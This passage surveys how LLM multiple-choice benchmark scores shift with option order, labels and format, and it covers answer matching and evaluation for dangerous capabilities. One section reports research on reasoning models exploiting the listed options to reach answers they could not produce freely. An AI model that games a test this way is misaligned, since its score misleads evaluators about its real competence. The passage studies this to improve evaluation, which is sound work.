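A statistically significant result applies only to the protocol that produced it. Qwen3-14B leads Gemma4-31B by 292 questions when the options are numbered and shown in one particular order, which is far too large a gap to be luck, but Gemma4-31B scores higher when the options have letters. The evaluator should calculate the gap under each of several reasonable protocols, including balanced option orders, and check that the same model leads each time. Comparing the models' overall score ranges across protocols can hide a stable gap, as it may have done for the Llama models in *SCORE*.

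Some of the variation across orders may come from random sampling. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that Grok 4's score on a small test called M-ARC varied a great deal when the options were shuffled. The score varied less across additional runs in a fixed order, so option order affected it in addition to sampling.

Answers that the parser can't read may also affect the ranking. If they count as wrong, recovering them could raise the lower model's score by at most its share of unread responses, and couldn't reduce the higher model's score. A 3-point lead would therefore hold if 2% of the lower model's responses were unread, but might not if 5% were. This assumes that the parser reads the remaining responses correctly, which someone has to confirm on a sample.

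If a lead fails any of these checks, the leaderboard should show the two models as tied. The evidence from the 26 configurations supports ranking Mixtral-8x7B above Llama-3.2-3B. Gemma4-12B and Qwen3-14B should share a place, because they are 0.1 points apart and their order reverses in 21 configurations.

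## Does a score that changes with format show missing knowledge or an inadequate test?

Suppose a model picks "heat" for the radiator question in one order and "solar" in another. It may have guessed right the first time without knowing the answer. It may know the answer but fail to show it in the second order. Or it may know enough to rule out some options but not enough to settle on one. Researchers have defended each explanation, and each leads to a different way of correcting the score.

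### Counting only the answers that survive a change

Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, compare a model to an expert who takes the same exam twice. An expert should choose the same answer wherever it appears in the list, so they argue that a model whose accuracy changes with answer order "isn't actually very competent" at the task. They ran ten open models on MMLU in its original order and in two random shuffles. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original and the shuffled version.

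All ten models scored lower on this measure than on ordinary accuracy. This was almost inevitable, because the measure removes right answers that became wrong after shuffling but doesn't add wrong answers that became right. The lower scores therefore don't show that shuffling makes the test harder, despite the paper's title.

A simple calculation helps to interpret them. Suppose a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Its ordinary accuracy is $A = k + (1-k)/4$, and its share of questions right in both orders is

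$$B = k + \frac{1-k}{16} = \frac{5A-1}{4}.$$

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Right in both orders, measured | Right in both orders, if it knows or guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Yi-34B | 75.8% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 69.0% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 54.7% | 39.8% | 43.4% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 51.7% | 38.0% | 39.6% |

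The two Llama 3 models scored almost exactly what the formula predicts, which is consistent with the lost answers being lucky guesses, but a mixture of firm mistakes and near-ties could produce the same total. The other models scored up to 3.6 points below the prediction. They may have had near-ties between two options on many questions, or the shuffled versions may really have been harder for them.

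Gupta and colleagues give a reason to suspect that the test is inadequate. More than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, and research on human exams suggests that a random order can make a question needlessly hard for weaker students. The models' scores fell most in problem-solving subjects such as mathematics, where shuffling is most likely to break up a numerical sequence.

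Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim about overstated knowledge in *PertEval*. They tested six models on questions from four MMLU subjects, then reworded the questions, reversed the options, changed the labels, put the options before the question and asked for a judgment on each option, all at once. GPT-4 got only 55.5% of the questions right in both the original and the altered version, 25.8 points below its original accuracy. They call the difference an overestimate of its knowledge.

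Option order explains little of that difference. On its own, reversing the options lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 2.1 points, while rewording lowered it by 6.6 and putting the options first by 11.2. Li and colleagues say none of these changes alters the knowledge required, and the people they asked to compare the versions mostly agreed. However, putting the options first also lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 11.5 points on world history questions that every model in a panel had originally answered correctly. An awkward layout seems a more likely cause of that drop than missing knowledge of history.

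In the altered version, the share of GPT-4's responses that included both the correct option and a wrong one also rose from 12% to 21.7%. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 had memorized the correct options but couldn't reject the others. But judging each option separately also makes it harder to compare them. Guessing would score only 6.25% on their measure, and every model did far better, so Li and colleagues don't conclude that the models know nothing.

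### Knowledge that a format hides

Robinson and colleagues argue that evaluators had "previously underestimated" what language models could do on multiple-choice tests, partly because option-text scoring can penalize a correct answer for its unusual wording. InstructGPT's results support this. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, its best option-text score was 82.4%, but it scored 97.6% when it was shown the lettered endings. The corresponding scores on a set of reading comprehension questions were 66.8% and 89.6%. Guessing can't explain a score of 97.6%, so the model must have had some ability that option-text scoring missed. But GPT-3 scored 5.6 and 7.0 points lower on the same two tests when it had to choose letters, so which format understates a model's knowledge depends on the model.

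Wang and colleagues defend instruction-tuned models similarly in *Look at the Text*. For the two models whose first token disagreed with the written answer on over half the questions, the written answers had less selection bias than the letter scores, even when the letter scores were corrected with PriDe. Some of the apparent bias therefore came from reading the wrong part of the output. But the written answers still changed when the options moved, so scoring them instead removed only part of the bias.

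A higher score in another format shows hidden knowledge only if that format doesn't help the model find the answer. Listing the options can reveal such knowledge, but it also gives the model information it can use to work out the answer.

### Partial knowledge and the best and worst cases

Ok and colleagues found that answers flip most often when a model is uncertain between its top two options. *Maya a1* (2026), a paper on a model that picks from listed options without writing text token by token, reports that the base model was right on 41.6% of the questions where its answer changed with option order and 78.6% of the others. The questions had at least three options, so guessing would give at most 33%, and the model apparently had some relevant knowledge even where its answer changed.

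Partial knowledge creates a problem for anyone who wants to score a model by its best or worst result on each question. The table shows what four kinds of behaviour would produce over the four rotations of a four-option question, if each attempt is independent except for the model that always chooses A:

| Behaviour | Average accuracy | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 25% | 68.4% | 0.4% |
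| Always chooses A | 25% | 100% | 0% |
| Rules out two wrong options, then guesses | 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| Has a 97% chance of being right | 97% | Almost 100% | 88.5% |

The model that can rule out two options clearly knows something, but it scores only about 6% if it must answer correctly in every rotation. If one correct answer is enough, it scores almost 94%, but so would a model that knows very little, and a model that always chose A would score 100%.

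Being right at least once and being right every time both become worse measures of knowledge as more formats are tested. A model guessing independently in each of 26 formats would be right at least once on 99.9% of questions. In the study of 26 configurations, Parupudi found that Gemma4-31B was right at least once on 98% of the questions, which is no better than guessing. It was right in all 26 on only 4%, although it scored 88% in the reference configuration. Even a model with a 97% chance of being right each time would get only 45% of the questions right in all 26 formats if its errors were independent.

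Neither the best-case nor the worst-case score therefore measures knowledge by itself. The average over balanced orders is more useful because adding more orders doesn't in itself raise or lower it. But including a format that the model can't handle still lowers the average for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Parupudi explicitly rejects the conclusions that the models are equally capable and that multiple-choice tests reveal nothing about ability.

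### Answering without the question

A stable score can also overstate knowledge if the options give away the answer. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested this by showing four open models the lettered options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag without the questions, along with worked examples in the same format. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was significantly higher than a baseline of always choosing the most common correct letter. Llama-2-70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag, 33 points above that baseline.

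To explain this result, they tested whether the models had memorized the answer letters. They restored the question but replaced all four options with the correct text, so a model could identify the right letter only from memory. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline. The models usually did worse when they judged one option at a time than when they saw all four, which suggests that they compared the options with each other. They could also sometimes work out what the question had been. Among 43 ARC cases in which Llama-2-70B chose correctly and had invented an answerable question, 42% of the invented questions matched the meaning of the original.

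Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how much information the options contain by training Qwen3-4B to pick the correct one without the question:

| Benchmark | Chance score | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | About 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | About 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
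| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |

MMLU-Pro has more options per question than MMLU, but its options reveal more about which answer is correct. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the added wrong options, and a trained model can apparently learn to recognize them. These accuracies show what a model could exploit, but they don't measure how much the models on a leaderboard rely on such clues. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that sees the question may also not need the clues.

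In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) question whether using the options is always a fault. They tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, with and without the question text. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC from the options alone. Reasoning before answering improved options-only accuracy in just 15 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, and it helped more often when the models had the question.

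They also read the models' reasoning. Some of it relied on superficial clues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false in themselves or tried to reconstruct the question. On ARC, the reconstructed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose correctly and 9% of the time when it chose wrongly. Reconstructing the question is a real skill, and students with partial knowledge use it too. But the models may have seen some of the questions in training, and written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

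Reading a model's reasoning can also help to repair a question. One question asked which item would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the correct answer.

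### Working back from the options

Even with the question in front of it, a model can use the options to avoid part of the work. It can solve $x^2 + x = 12$ by trying 2, 3, 5 and 6 in turn. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much this helps with 27 models on 15 benchmarks. They compared accuracy when a model reasoned with the options in view and when it had to answer without any. To allow for lucky guesses among $k$ options, they calculated

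$$E = A_{\text{options}} - \left(A_{\text{free}} + \frac{1-A_{\text{free}}}{k}\right).$$

If a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them, guessing at random on the questions it couldn't answer would raise the 60% to 70%. Raman and colleagues call the remaining 20 points exploitation.

Models with more than about 50 billion weights scored 30 to 40 points higher when given the options, before any allowance for guessing. About 23% of the cases that reasoning models got right only with the options had an innocent explanation, which is that the model worked out a slightly wrong answer and then picked the nearest option. In a related test, models first reasoned without the options. Replacing one option in each question, sometimes the correct one, with an option meaning "none of the above" lowered most models' accuracy by 2 to 15 points.

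The gap probably includes some grading errors. Raman and colleagues marked the free answers with fixed rules instead of a second model, so a correct answer in unexpected wording could count as wrong. They left out questions whose reference answers their rules couldn't handle, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also acknowledge evidence that multiple choice can lower scores, but they studied only how it raises them.

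In their results, multiple choice was still a good guide to free-answer accuracy if the model finished reasoning before it saw the options and then chose immediately. This works for models that can answer without further reasoning, but a model that always reasons can start reasoning again once it sees the options.

### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose leaving out the options. In answer matching, the tested model answers the question in its own words, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as the reference answer. They first tested this on difficult competition mathematics, where a program can reliably check free-form answers. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement.

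| Method | Agreement with the program (Scott's π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as a judge, without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but the two methods often disagreed about which questions the model got right. Under ordinary multiple choice, most disagreements were on questions the model got right with the options and wrong without them.

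People graded the free answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions. When recent models judged whether those answers matched the reference answers, they agreed with the human graders about as consistently as two graders agreed with each other. On the GPQA Diamond questions that suited this method, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, and the best model scored 60%. Some models also changed rank. On MMLU-Pro, for example, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B dropped in the ranking, while several GPT models rose.

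These results are strong evidence that multiple choice is a poor substitute for free answers. The comparison uses free answers as the standard, so it doesn't show that multiple-choice tests record choices wrongly. Chandak and colleagues accept that multiple choice reliably measures multiple-choice performance.

Answer matching is unsuitable for many multiple-choice questions, because some make sense only with their options and others have several correct answers. Removing these questions cut the two benchmarks by more than half and raised the share of science and mathematics questions. Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit by giving vague answers or several answers at once. They suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well, so that readers can be suspicious of a model that does well only under answer matching.

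### Estimating the most a system could do

In a test for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, the evaluator wants to know the most that a determined person could get out of the model. A score that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high, because a developer could release the model without the safeguards it needs. Robinson and colleagues' argument therefore matters more here. If an evaluator had tested InstructGPT's reading comprehension only by option text, the model would have scored 23 points lower than it did with letters. The evaluator should therefore try several formats, allow the model to reason, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

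Choosing the highest of many scores also inflates the result through luck. On a test of 200 four-option questions, a model that only guesses would typically score about 31% on the best of 26 independent attempts. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the format on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another. Giving credit for any question the model got right at least once would inflate the score far more.

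A high multiple-choice score can also exaggerate the danger. Raman and colleagues warn that it may reflect "proficiency in exploiting the test rather than true competence". Someone looking for a recipe usually has no four options to give the model, and a model that recognizes the right step may be unable to produce it. But someone who already has several methods in mind might ask which one works, and then the model's ability to choose is part of the risk. Testing with and without the options covers both situations. The evaluator should also measure accuracy when the model sees only the options. If a model scores 60% with the question and 55% without it, the test provides very little evidence about its knowledge of the subject.

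### Judging whether a system can be relied on

Critics of benchmarks have long doubted that success on them carries over to ordinary work. According to Chandak and colleagues, Frederick Kelly, who introduced multiple-choice questions in 1916, later warned that tests built on them reduce learning to finding shortcuts. Anyone who wants to rely on a system needs to know how often it will be right in use, and knowledge it shows only in a favourable format is of little help to them.

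Gupta and colleagues' strict count suits this purpose better than it suits measuring knowledge, because a user who gets a wrong answer isn't helped by the model being right when the options are in another order. After the options were shuffled, Llama-3-70B-Instruct gave wrong answers to about 6% of the questions it had first got right, and Gemma-7B-Instruct to more than 26%.

A strict count still depends on how many orders the evaluator tries. In *Maya a1*, two random orders revealed 56% of the unstable questions with five options and 48% of those with twelve, while four orders revealed 92% and 82%, respectively. Ok and colleagues found that the four rotations of four options caught about 77% of the questions whose result changed anywhere among the 24 possible orders.

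The test formats should also resemble the intended use. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of the tasks resembled multiple choice, so for a general chatbot, performance on free-form answers matters more than stability under reordering. If a company's software always asks the model to choose from a list, reordering that list is a relevant test, but putting the options before the question, as Li and colleagues did, probably isn't.

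A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. When Hanna and Feng added reasoning to their two-stage method, which hides the options at first, GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate on MMLU was about 2 points lower than when it reasoned with the options in view, but its accuracy was 3.3 points lower. Someone who measured only flips would think the two-stage method was more dependable, although it gave more wrong answers. A stable mistake is also harder to notice, because the model repeats its wrong answer when the options are reordered. The base model in *Maya a1* was wrong on about 21% of the questions where its answer never changed.
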